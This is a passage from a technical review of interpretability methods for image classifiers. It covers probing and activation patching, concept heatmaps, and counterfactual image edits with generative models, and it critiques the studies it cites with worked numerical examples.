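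The indirect effect of a concept doesn't measure that concept alone. The counterfactual image may change several findings at once, and Singla and colleagues found that the same unit could be relevant to more than one. If two concepts share units, any effect transmitted through those units is counted for both. A concept with many units also has more ways to transmit an effect, so a random control should use the same number of units.

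### Information the network has but does not use

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and patching on a task simple enough to control completely. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes, each aligned with the patch grid. It reached 100% accuracy on test images. They made pairs of images, for example one with a square and a rectangle and one with only the square. At each layer, they patched tokens between the model's runs on the two images. Separately, they trained probes to read the count from a single token.

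| Token | Layers | Accuracy of a probe for the count | Does patching transfer the other image's count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in both images | Middle | Low but rising | Yes |
| Object in both images | Final | Above 90% | No |
| Class token | Middle | Above 90% | No |
| Class token | Final | Above 90% | Yes |

The first row is the most surprising because the square appears in both images, yet copying its token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. The token must have carried information about the rest of the image that the probe could barely detect. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers is still writing information from the object tokens to the class token, which would override anything patched into the class token at that stage.

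The second row is partly a result of the architecture, since nothing in the object tokens after the last layer reaches the classification layer. Huang and Chang used one network and 20 pairs of images, and with more objects the patches often transferred only part of the count. Their results show that a probe can be accurate where patching has little effect, and the reverse, but not how often either happens in ordinary classifiers.

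Other networks show the same divergence. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the probes' directions had almost no effect on performance. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) cites a language-model study in which changing a user attribute required intervening at a later layer than the one where a probe read it best. This is another reason not to choose a layer by its probe's accuracy.

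*Representation Is Not Reliance*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, extracts candidate shortcut concepts from a network trained on biased images and looks for the same concepts in a network trained without the bias. The concepts remained distinct and spatially coherent in the second network, and they became predictive of the label again when the test images had the biased distribution. Finding a shortcut in the activations therefore doesn't distinguish a network that relies on it from one that doesn't. Weakening the concepts did change how much the predictions relied on them, and this kind of evidence can distinguish the two networks.

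### Correlated concepts

Even with an intervention, an analyst can credit the wrong concept if the vector contains more than its name suggests. Suppose a layer has one unit for water and one for reeds, and reeds appear in 95% of water images and no land images, as in the earlier toy example. The difference between the average activations for water and land images is then (1, 0.95), which an analyst might label "water". Suppose also that the class score is twice the reed activation and doesn't depend on the water activation. Removing the vector from an image with both features lowers the score from 2 to about 0.05, entirely because the reed activation falls.

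The best remedy is to fit the vector to water images without reeds, which gives (1, 0). If there are too few such images, the analyst can subtract the overlap with a reed vector, but then has to decide which concept to assign the shared part to.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, assign the shared part by a fixed rule. For each layer, their method divides the variance of the activations among all the labelled concepts, the outcome (the label the network was trained to predict) and an unexplained remainder:

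1. It finds the weighted mixture of concepts and the weighted mixture of activations that vary together most strongly. It subtracts these and repeats the search on what is left, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total association.
2. Within each mixture, it ranks the concepts by weight and credits each with only the variance that the higher-ranked ones haven't already explained.

Sex alone might explain 60% of a mixture's variance, income alone 50%, and both together 65%. If sex has the larger weight, it gets credit for 60% and income gets the remaining 5%. Dividing credit this way reduces false alarms, but it could credit the wrong concept if the concept the network uses has noisier labels.

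Rane and colleagues tested ICON on skin-cancer images by adding a microscope-lens artefact to between 0% and 90% of the melanomas in the training data. As that share rose, the importance ICON assigned to the artefact in the network's final scores rose from about 0% to 43%. They then tested the network trained without the artefact on test sets where the artefact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON assigned the artefact less than 1% importance, while a linear probe assigned it up to 12%. Both this network and one that had learned to use the artefact as a shortcut responded to it in their early layers, but it affected the output only in the second network.

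They also audited a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports that attribution. In a second network, which predicted age, a probe ranked employment status first and sex second among the concepts other than age. ICON attributed almost none of the output to either, and a test found no significant dependence on them once age and the other concepts were known. About 22% of the variance in the predicted age remained unexplained, either because the list lacked a concept or because the network encoded one nonlinearly.

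ICON involves no intervention, and Rane and colleagues do not establish when its results can be interpreted causally. It is most useful for narrowing a long list of correlated concepts before ablating or patching the ones that remain.

### Activations that no image produces

In the two-unit example, removing the water component left an activation of −1.12. Many convolutional networks set negative activations to zero, so no image could produce that value after they do this. Harradon and colleagues warned of unrealistic combinations of activations, which are harder to notice because each activation can be in its normal range. Mediation analysis can create such combinations when it combines concept units from one image with the remaining units from another.

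One check is to measure how far the edited activations are from the nearest activations of real images, and compare that with the usual distance between real images. Another is to apply the change gradually, as *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* does by patching at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% strength. An effect that appears only at full strength is more likely to be an artefact than one that appears at 25%, although it could also come from a real threshold in the network.

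Random directions provide a fair control only if the activations change by the same amount along them. In a layer of 2,048 units, an activation vector of length 30 typically has a component of only about 0.7 along a random direction. If its component along the water direction is 10, removing the random component changes the activations much less and will almost certainly have a smaller effect. The control should instead move the activations by 10 along the random direction. Since real activations may hardly vary in that direction, the analyst should also try steps of the same size along vectors for unrelated concepts.

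Scores for unrelated classes help distinguish a specific effect from general damage. If removing water lowers the "pelican", "teapot" and "violin" scores by 3 points each, the edit has probably disrupted the network in general. If the "teapot" and "violin" scores hardly change, the effect is specific to "pelican". Another useful check is to set the water component to the land average in images without water. Their scores should change very little, and a large change would suggest that the vector represents something other than water.

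## Drawing the concept on the image

Ablating or patching a concept gives one number for the whole image. To check what the concept vector responds to, an analyst also needs to see where the concept appears in the image. A concept presence map shows where the network detects the concept, while a concept contribution map shows how much the concept adds to the class score at each location. The two often look alike, so it is easy to mislabel a presence map as a contribution map.

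### From a vector to a heatmap

The simplest presence map takes four steps:

1. Take the dot product of the concept vector with the activations in each cell.
2. Rectify the results, which means setting negative values to zero.
3. Normalise them by dividing by the largest, so that they run from 0 to 1.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the picture.

Suppose a layer has two units and a grid of 2 by 2 cells, and the vector for "water" is (0.8, −0.6). The last two columns of the table are for the contribution map. The slope is how fast the class score rises as a cell's activations move along the vector.

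| Cell | Activations | Dot product | Presence | Slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, sky | 0, 5 | −3 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Top right, branch | 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom left, open lake | 5, 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right, bird in shallow water | 4, 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The presence map is brightest on the open lake. To get a contribution map, the analyst multiplies each dot product by the slope in the same cell. The brightest cell in this map is the one with the bird. The network responds to water most strongly on the lake, but most of the score comes from the water around the bird.

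The contribution estimates how much the score would fall if the water component in that cell went to zero. Like any gradient-based estimate, it is exact only if the slope stays constant as the component goes to zero. Measuring the effect directly would require setting the component in one cell to a replacement value and running the remaining layers, once for every cell.

In the last feature maps of a ResNet-50, the slope is the same in every cell because the network averages the cells before it weights them. The two maps therefore differ only in scale and sign. The presence map looks the same whether the slope is zero or the concept decides the prediction.

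### Concepts that are present but unused

In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) drew both kinds of map for a deepfake detector, a network that classifies faces as real or manipulated. The detector was an Xception convolutional network trained on a standard collection of real and manipulated face videos. They extracted 16 concepts from its twelfth block, each with two vectors. The decoding vector *w* detects the concept, and the encoding vector is the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears. The two can differ because *w* also has to ignore the other concepts to detect its own well.

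Their black-and-white presence map marks every patch where *w* · *x* is greater than a learned threshold. For the contribution map, they construct artificial activations in which every concept is exactly at its threshold. They subtract the class score for those activations from the image's class score and divide the difference among concepts and patches. They also report the remainder, which no concept explains.

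Four of the 16 concepts hardly affected the output. One of them mostly covered the background, and its overlap with the background (the area they shared divided by the area covered by either) was 29%. Its sensitivity score, which is positive when a concept favours a class, was −0.13 for "real" and 0.03 for "fake". By contrast, a concept found around the lower lip overlapped by at most 7% with any part of the face but scored 0.97 for "fake". A reader who saw only the presence maps would probably have thought that the background concept affected the output more.

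Vanian and colleagues tested whether the concepts together account for the prediction by replacing one image's concept coefficients with another's and running the rest of the network. The new prediction matched that of the image that supplied the coefficients in 87.34% of cases. Some of these matches would have occurred without the swap, because the two images already had the same prediction. This would be true of half of all pairs if they were drawn at random from equal numbers of each class. The researchers also corrected 99.8% of misclassified images by adding or removing chosen concepts. That figure is hard to interpret without the success rate for random directions, because there are only two classes and the researchers could choose among 16 concepts. Neither test evaluates the maps directly, because neither checks which pixels the coefficients came from.

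### Combining presence with attribution

Many methods build a contribution map from two parts, a presence map and an attribution of the class score to the activations. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) fits a difference-of-means vector to example images and averages it over all cells, leaving one weight *p*ᵢ per feature map. To make the presence map, it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and sets any negative values to zero, as in the 2 by 2 example.

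The method sets the scale from the example images instead of dividing by the largest value in the image. It first computes the contraharmonic mean of each example's map, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. For the rectified values 0, 0, 4 and 2, this is 20/6, or 3.3, compared with an ordinary mean of 1.5, so it stays close to the values of the bright cells. The top of the scale is the median over images with the concept, and the bottom is the median over images without it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the open lake, with a value of 4, gets 0.75, and the shallow water, with a value of 2, gets 0.25.

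For the attribution they apply integrated gradients to the feature maps, starting from a baseline of all zeros. They keep the positive values and rescale them so that their sum is the rise in the class's score over the baseline, divided by the largest such rise for any class. The attribution of the concept is then

a = Σ over cells [M × Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ × IGᵢ)],

where M is the presence map, p̂ᵢ is the positive part of the weight divided by the largest weight, and IGᵢ is the rescaled attribution of feature map *i* in that cell. If a cell has attributions of 0.3 and 0.1, weights of 1 and 0.5, and a presence of 0.5, it adds 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.05), or 0.175. Leaving out the sum over cells gives a contribution map.

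In one example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. That share doesn't measure how much the score would fall if the spots were removed. If a concept raises two feature maps equally, and one adds 2 to the score while the other subtracts 2, removing the concept would leave the score unchanged, but the method discards the −2 and gives the concept a positive attribution. Attributions of different concepts also can't be added together, as De Santis and colleagues point out, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" share both image regions and feature maps.

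De Santis and colleagues tested the attributions on networks trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Each class had its own letter, which they added in a coloured square to anywhere from 0% to 100% of the training images. They then measured accuracy on images with the wrong letter. As the letters became more common in training, accuracy fell and the attributions moved from the object to the letter in much the same way. TCAV scores stayed high for both the object and the letter, because they don't depend on the size of the slopes.

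The zebra letter was an exception. The network trained on fully tagged images classified any image with neither a "C" nor a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z", so the "Z" correctly received an attribution close to zero. The network relied instead on the absence of the other two letters, which a map can't show because an absent letter has no location on the image.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to collect example images. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, and a text-prompted segmentation model outlines them in the training images. *ConEx* keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the class's images and whose outlines overlap the object enough. For each attribute, it fits a difference-of-means vector to 100 segments that show the attribute and 100 that show other concepts. Masking each segment's surroundings in every layer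 keeps them out of the activations, which should make these vectors less dependent on background than vectors fitted to whole images.

Their contribution map also multiplies presence by attribution, but the attribution comes from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to how much each contributed. If a unit has a share of 2 and its inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The formula for concept *k* is

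contribution map = Mₖ × Σᵢ (positive part of pᵢ × Sᵢ),

where Sᵢ is the share that reaches feature map *i* in that cell.

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same backward pass but keeps only the shares that pass through the units representing the chosen concept. It sets the other shares in that layer to zero and continues down to the pixels. In the example above, keeping only the first input would send 1.5 further back and discard 0.5. This produces a map of the evidence that reached the class through that concept, at pixel resolution, so there is no coarse grid to enlarge. However, the rule for dividing the shares is a convention, and the method computes them without removing anything from the network.

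Elisha and colleagues do include an intervention, which sets to zero the regions where a concept's presence map exceeds its own mean. The relative fall in the class probability becomes the concept's weight. If masking "yellow beak" lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.2, the concept gets a weight of 0.75. The final map is the sum of the contribution maps of all the class's concepts, each multiplied by its weight.

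They evaluated the final maps with insertion and deletion tests, which restore or remove pixels in the order of the map and record the class's output. Higher is better for insertion and lower for deletion. The table shows what happened on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 when they replaced relevance propagation with other attribution methods:

| Attribution method | Alone: insertion / deletion | Within ConEx: insertion / deletion |
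|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.54 / 15.49 | 56.99 / 9.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 / 12.68 | 58.68 / 8.92 |
| Integrated Iterated Attributions | 58.39 / 9.48 | 58.96 / 8.65 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | not in this comparison | 59.21 / 8.34 |

ConEx improves every method and nearly removes the differences between them, so most of the improvement must come from the concept maps and their weights. But ConEx computes the weights by masking regions and measuring the fall in probability, which is close to what the deletion test does, so the test favours this design. The scores also apply to the sum of all concepts, so a good score does not show that the "yellow beak" map locates the beak correctly.

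In one study, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE, and 34.3% with MCD, a method that finds concepts without labels. These figures measure whether people can recognise the concepts, which is useful for naming them, but they are weak evidence of whether the classifier uses them.

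### Maps made by activation patching

A map can also be made without a concept vector, by patching activations for one part of the image at a time. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi and colleagues, 2026) does this with vision transformers. According to Wang and Lu, the method estimates how much an image patch contributes by injecting the model's internal states for that patch into a neutral context. If the class score rises from 1 to 1.8 after the injection, the patch gets 0.8. Repeating this for 196 patches gives a 14 by 14 map of measured changes in the output.

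An injection map shows which patches are sufficient in the neutral context, so the meaning of its numbers depends on that context. An occlusion map shows which patches are necessary in the photograph. For the earlier classifier that needs only one of a dog's eyes, both eyes would be bright in the injection map and dark in the occlusion map.

By the middle layers, the injected states also contain information from other patches. A high value may therefore be partly due to something elsewhere in the image, even though the patching was done correctly.

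### Does a deep cell still represent the region above it?

All these maps assume that a cell in a late layer represents the part of the image at the same position. Wang and Lu tested this by tracing the effect of a cue through a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Their main datasets were Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars picture combines a car with a background and a second object. In Waterbirds, the cue was the entire background, and they replaced it with one of the opposite type. They kept only the pairs of original and altered images in which the replacement lowered the predicted class's score by at least 0.5.

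For each pair they ran both images and saved the activations after every block. At one layer at a time, they then replaced the activations in the cue's region with those from the image without the cue:

h̃ = (1 − M) × h⁺ + M × h⁻.

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations with and without the cue, and M is 1 in the cue's region and 0 elsewhere. A cell is in the region if the cue covers at least a quarter of the cell.

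They calculated two quantities at each layer. Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that lies in the cue's region:

L = (sum of |h⁺ − h⁻| over cells in the region) / (sum of |h⁺ − h⁻| over all cells),

where |h⁺ − h⁻| is the length of the difference vector in one cell. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect on the class score that the replacement undoes:

W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue).

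Suppose the "waterbird" score is 5 on a lake and 3 on land, a difference of 2. If replacing the region in an early layer lowers the score from 5 to 3.2, withdrawability is 1.8/2, or 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers the score only to 4.7, withdrawability is 0.3/2, or 0.15, so that region no longer controls most of the effect.

Wang and Lu say that locality has declined when it stays at or below half its first value for two layers in a row. They say that a cue is locked in when withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for three. The depth in the last column runs from 0 for the first layer they tested to 1 for the last:

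| Dataset and network | Locality declines first | Cue becomes locked in | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, vision transformer | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, vision transformer | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

The first percentage covers only pairs in which both events happened. A depth of 0.61 in the ResNet-50 is in the layers with a 14 by 14 grid, before the 7 by 7 grid that most concept maps use. A depth of 0.57 in the transformer is around the seventh of twelve blocks.

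Several controls support the main finding. Replacing the background with another of the same type, or changing random cells outside the cue's region, did not reproduce the pattern. Enlarging the region delayed lock-in but did not prevent it, so some of the lost influence had only moved to neighbouring cells. When Wang and Lu built the cue-free images a second way, the depths for 2,312 images had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the original depths and a median difference of 0.11.

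They also trained a small network to reconstruct the cue-free activations and applied it at every layer. The correction worked best before lock-in in 83% to 91% of the cases where lock-in occurred. This is useful evidence because the definition of lock-in does not involve the small network.

The evidence that locality declines first is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because locality has to fall only to half its first value, while withdrawability has to fall to 0.2. If both fell from 1 at the same rate, locality would pass its threshold first. In the transformer, some loss of control is also inevitable because the patch tokens can't affect the output after the last block. But the median depths are well before that point, so the architecture alone doesn't explain them.

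On Waterbirds, the cue's region is everything except the bird, including cells that are only a quarter background. If ResNet-50's locality starts near 1 and falls below half, most of the difference caused by a new background must lie in cells almost entirely covered by the bird, even in pictures where the bird is small. This is surprising but may be true. The result comes from a single preprint, and other researchers should reproduce it before anyone treats the depths as general facts about classifiers.

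If the result holds, maps from late layers need more cautious captions, because a bright cell on the bird may carry evidence that came from the lake. ConEx draws its maps from the last convolutional layer, so they show which cells hold the evidence but may not show which pixels supplied it. Even an exact contribution for each cell wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't show where the cell's information came from.

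Using an earlier layer helps because its cells are smaller and closer to their original places, but De Santis and colleagues found that early layers did not recognise "car" well. A sensible approach is to draw the map at several depths, prefer the deepest layer at which replacing the region still undoes most of the cue's effect, and confirm the result by changing the pixels.

A concept vector can also miss part of a cue's influence. Wang and Lu used the LEACE method to erase everything a linear probe could use to detect the cue at one layer. The accuracy of a probe near the output fell from 92.4% to 50.4%, where 50% is chance. But the distance between the predictions and those for the cue-free images was still 27% of its original size. A presence map drawn with a linear vector after this erasure would be almost blank, even though the cue still affected the output.

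### Display choices that mislead

The same values can produce very different pictures depending on how they are scaled to brightness. Dividing each map by its own largest value gives every image a fully bright cell, even if the concept is absent. An image with dot products of 0, 0, 0.04 and 0.02 gets the same map as one with 0, 0, 4 and 2. Visual-TCAV and ConEx avoid this by taking the scale from examples of the concept. A fixed scale has a smaller drawback, since all values above its maximum look equally bright. For contribution maps, the scale should be in units of the class score, with the total printed beside the picture.

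A threshold can make small differences look large. In the deepfake detector's presence maps, a patch just below the threshold disappears, while one just above it looks the same as one far above it. A threshold at the map's own mean, as in the masking step of ConEx, selects a region even in an image that barely contains the concept, because some cells are always above the mean unless every cell has the same value. Showing the map at two or three thresholds, or without one, lets the viewer see how much the highlighted region depends on the threshold.

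Smoothing makes a map look more precise than it is. Enlarging a 7 by 7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels spreads 49 values over 50,176 pixels. Interpolation produces curved edges that may seem to follow the outline of a wing, although the network produced only one value for each block of 1,024 pixels. The analyst can show the unsmoothed blocks next to the smoothed map, or draw the cell boundaries over it.

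Rectifying removes evidence against the class. In the 2 by 2 example, the sky contributes −0.6, and the four contributions add up to 2.8. With the negative value hidden, the visible contributions add up to 3.4, and the sky looks irrelevant. A colour scale with white at zero and different colours for positive and negative values keeps this information. Rectifying is easier to defend for presence maps, because a negative dot product usually means that the concept is absent.

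The example images printed beside a map can also mislead. Vanian and colleagues named their concepts partly by looking at the five images that activated each one most strongly. If a concept is active in 10,000 images, those five are only 0.05% of them and may share a property that the rest lack, like the Boeing 737s that dominated the landing-gear feature of the aircraft classifier. A fairer selection also includes random images from the middle and lower parts of the activation range. Since a strong activation may have little effect on the score, the analyst should also show the images in which the concept contributes most to the score, and state how each image was chosen.

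## Changing the feature in a generated image

A map can show that a dog's head matters to a classifier, but not whether the colour of the fur, the ears or the length of the muzzle is responsible, because all three occupy the same cells. Other properties have no single location. Age shows in the skin, hair and posture, and symmetry is a relation between two halves of a picture. Even a map of the right region doesn't show how the region would have to change to alter the prediction. An edited image can show this, for example by giving the same dog black fur instead of white, with the class score printed beside each version. If nothing else changed, the difference between the scores is the effect of the fur colour.

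### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that such edits estimate. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), and a classifier output *f*,

causal concept effect = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)].

E is the average over images made by a process that turns concepts into pictures, such as a drawing program or a generative model. The effect depends on this process because the process determines which images the average covers and what stays fixed when C changes.

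Without the two "do"s, the formula compares existing images that have the concept with existing images that lack it. This gives a different number, as it did with the reeds in the earlier toy model. Goyal and colleagues measured the difference between the two numbers using pictures of a single bar, where the class was the bar's orientation and the concept was its colour. Suppose 60 of 100 horizontal bars and 40 of 100 vertical bars are red, and the rest are green. A classifier that uses only orientation and makes no mistakes has an average "horizontal" output of 0.6 on red bars and 0.4 on green ones. Comparing existing images therefore suggests that colour has an effect of 0.2, although repainting a bar would not change the output.

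Because a program drew the bars, the researchers could repaint each one and measure the true effect. The first row of the table is the case just described:

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Comparing existing images | Generator, new pairs | Generator, edited originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
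| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

For photographs, which no program can redraw, they trained a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder builds an image from a code, a class label and a value for the concept. For the "new pairs" column, they drew random codes and decoded each one twice, with the concept on and off. These estimates came within 0.05 of the true effect. For the last column, they encoded a real image, decoded it with the concept flipped and compared the classifier's outputs on the two images. This method captured only about half of the effect in two rows and almost none of it in another. It also compares a real image with a generated one, so any other change the autoencoder makes counts towards the effect.

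The first version also did well on photographs of bathrooms and showers into which the researchers had pasted an object. In the most biased setting, it estimated the effect at 0.65, while comparing existing images gave 0.84. The true effect was 0.69. For blond hair in CelebA, the true effect was unknown, so they used a second generator as the reference. Agreement between two generators is weaker evidence, because both may have learned the same associations from the same kind of faces.

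Goyal and colleagues suggest two tests for a generator when the true effect is unknown. The first is to switch the class itself on and off, which should have a large effect. On coloured digits, the measured effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2 (the measure averages over ten outputs, and only two of them can change by 1). The second is to switch a dummy concept assigned at random, which should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. The dummy test is easier to pass than the case in the first row of the table, however, because a random concept isn't correlated with anything the generator could change by mistake.

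### StylEx

To estimate a causal concept effect, the analyst has to name the concept first. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, a Google method that searches for properties instead. It builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator controlled by numbers called style coordinates. Many of these coordinates each change one recognisable property, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

An ordinary generator learns only to make realistic images, and may leave out details that the classifier depends on. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the generator's training. An encoder turns a real image into a code, and the generator rebuilds the image from this code and the classifier's output for the original. One loss penalises images that a second network can tell from real ones, and another penalises differences between the original and the rebuilt image. A third, the classifier loss, is the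 Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs for those two images.

The search for influential coordinates then works as follows:

1. Take images that the classifier does not assign to the target class. In each, move every style coordinate up and down and record the change in the target's score.
2. Average the changes over the images and select the coordinate and direction with the largest increase. Ignore any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
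3. Remove the images on which the selected change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

The third step favours properties that affect different images. Suppose that adding glasses and greying the eyebrows each raise the "old" score on the same six faces, while adding wrinkles raises it on four others. After picking glasses, the search picks wrinkles next, even if greying the eyebrows has a larger average effect over all ten faces.

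The explanation consists of pairs of images, original and edited, with the classifier's probability in the corner of each. For one leaf, each of three edits changed the probability only slightly, but together they reversed the classification. The table gives the share of 1,000 images whose label changed when the researchers altered up to ten coordinates:

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Classifier in the training |
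|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Sick or healthy leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Disease in retinal images | 0.0% | 100% |

The ordinary generator produced only healthy retinas, so none of its coordinates could show the disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates rarely changed the classifier's label, but changing 40 did so in 94% of images.

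A high flip rate shows that the edits change the classifier's output, but not that their visible parts are responsible. A generator that has learned to reproduce the classifier's outputs could do so partly with faint patterns that people overlook. The first two losses discourage this but don't rule it out. All the viewers who described the top coordinate for perceived age mentioned glasses, so at least that edit had a clear visible meaning.

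### Counterfactual images from diffusion models

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. To edit a photograph, these methods add some noise to it, then use the model to remove the noise while the classifier's gradient steers each step towards another class. The aim is a counterfactual image that stays as close to the original as possible.

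The classifier learned from clean pictures, so its gradient on a noisy one is unreliable. DiME, the method in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), removes the noise at every step before it applies the classifier. According to *FiRe* (2026), this takes a lot of computation. Starting from a partly noised photograph also limits what can change. *Back to the Feature* (2025) points out that the late, low-noise steps mostly form local texture and hardly alter the overall structure. Seeing only texture changes therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores shape.

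A more serious problem is that an adversarial example meets the same goal. This is an image with a slight, noise-like change that flips the label but means nothing to a person. *DocVCE* (2025) reports that steering a diffusion model directly with the classifier's gradient generally produces such examples. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) builds adversarial attacks through a diffusion model, which turns them into visible changes. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, to keep the edit meaningful. *Back to the Feature* objects that the edit then depends on the second classifier as well as the one under study. If the second classifier responds to beak shape and the one under study doesn't, the beak may change anyway.

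Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, object that most such images are impossible to interpret. In their example, an earlier method turns a jay into a bulbul (another songbird) by changing the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Any of these could have changed the prediction. Their remedy is to fix a region R in advance and look for an image *x* that satisfies two conditions:

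- the classifier assigns *x* to the target class
- outside R, *x* is identical to the original.

The edit can be limited to one region of the image, so changing only the head or only the body gives two separate explanations. The editing model was trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. At each step it estimates the finished image, and the classifier's gradient on that estimate steers the next step. One way to choose the region is to add up the absolute integrated-gradients attributions in small square cells and keep the cells with the largest sums, up to a chosen share of the image. An outline of the animal or a user's brush strokes can also define the region.

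They tested the method with a ResNet-50 on three pairs of classes. Each entry in the table gives the FID, a distance between the statistics of edited and real images (lower means more realistic), followed by the share of images whose label changed:

| What may change | Zebra and sorrel horse | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, Augustin and colleagues | 33.1; 57.8% | 46.9; 99.0% | 46.6; 98.5% |
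| 10% chosen by integrated gradients | 8.0; 94.7% | 17.2; 100% | 23.0; 100% |
| The outlined animal | 32.8; 98.9% | 37.2; 99.4% | 52.0; 99.2% |
| A random shape covering 10–20% | 6.7; 87.6% | 9.0; 96.6% | 12.4; 96.9% |

The FID values are low partly because the method is designed to leave pixels outside the region unchanged. When the region covers the whole animal, the advantage over the older method largely disappears, and for the cats the older method does better. Sobieski and colleagues attribute the rise in FID to the complexity of the objects and the smaller number of images in that test.

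In the last row, which matters more for a causal reading, editing a randomly placed shape changed the label almost as often as editing the region that integrated gradients had selected. The method can evidently insert enough evidence for the new class almost anywhere, so a changed label doesn't show that the region was important to the original prediction. It does show that something inside the region caused the new prediction, which is still useful. A user who turned a cat into a "tiger" by editing either the paws or the snout learned that tiger colouring in either place was enough. But restricting the edit to a region doesn't separate colour from texture within the paws, and it can't rule out an adversarial pattern there.

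### Changing a property gradually

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, go back to named properties but study individual images. They use an editor that follows written instructions such as "change the fur color to black". A setting *s* controls how strongly:

predicted noise = (prediction without the instruction) + s × (prediction with it − prediction without it).

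Raising *s* in small steps gives a series of pictures in which the fur gradually darkens. The proposed score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average absolute slope of the classifier's output along the series. It can detect effects that a comparison of two images misses. Suppose that, over five pictures, a face classifier's "young" output starts at 0.9 for brown hair, falls through 0.5 to 0.1 as the hair turns grey, then rises through 0.5 to 0.9 as it turns platinum blond. The first and last pictures have the same output, so comparing only those two would show no effect. Estimating the slope at each picture from its neighbours gives magnitudes of 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, so the score is 0.32. The score doesn't show whether the output rises or falls. It also depends on the step size, so scores are comparable only between series made in the same way.

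To test it, they trained three networks to tell cats from dogs: one on ordinary data, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. The network trained on dark cats was 94% accurate on test images with the same colours and 46% accurate on images with the colours reversed, so it clearly relied on fur colour. When the editor darkened a light-furred dog, both biased networks switched their predictions to match the new colour, and the unbiased one did not. Yet the scores for this image were close together, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, so the curve of outputs is worth showing beside the score. The scores differed more for the test images of dark-furred cats, averaging 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

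The score comes with a significance test, which shuffles the order of the outputs 10,000 times and checks whether the original order gives an unusual value. The test separates a systematic response from noise, but it doesn't measure how large the response is. Darkening the background behind the same dog gave significant results for all three networks, including one with a score of only 0.00006.

The second experiment needed no generative model. Some skin-lesion photographs contain colourful patches, which occur with harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler trained four networks on data in which half of the moles had patches and four on data without any. They then gradually blended real patches into melanoma images. The scores were 0.0021 to 0.0053 for the biased networks and at most 0.0006 for the unbiased ones. The biased ResNet-18 eventually classified the melanomas as harmless. This experiment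 provides stronger evidence than the fur experiment because the patches were real and the rest of the picture stayed the same.

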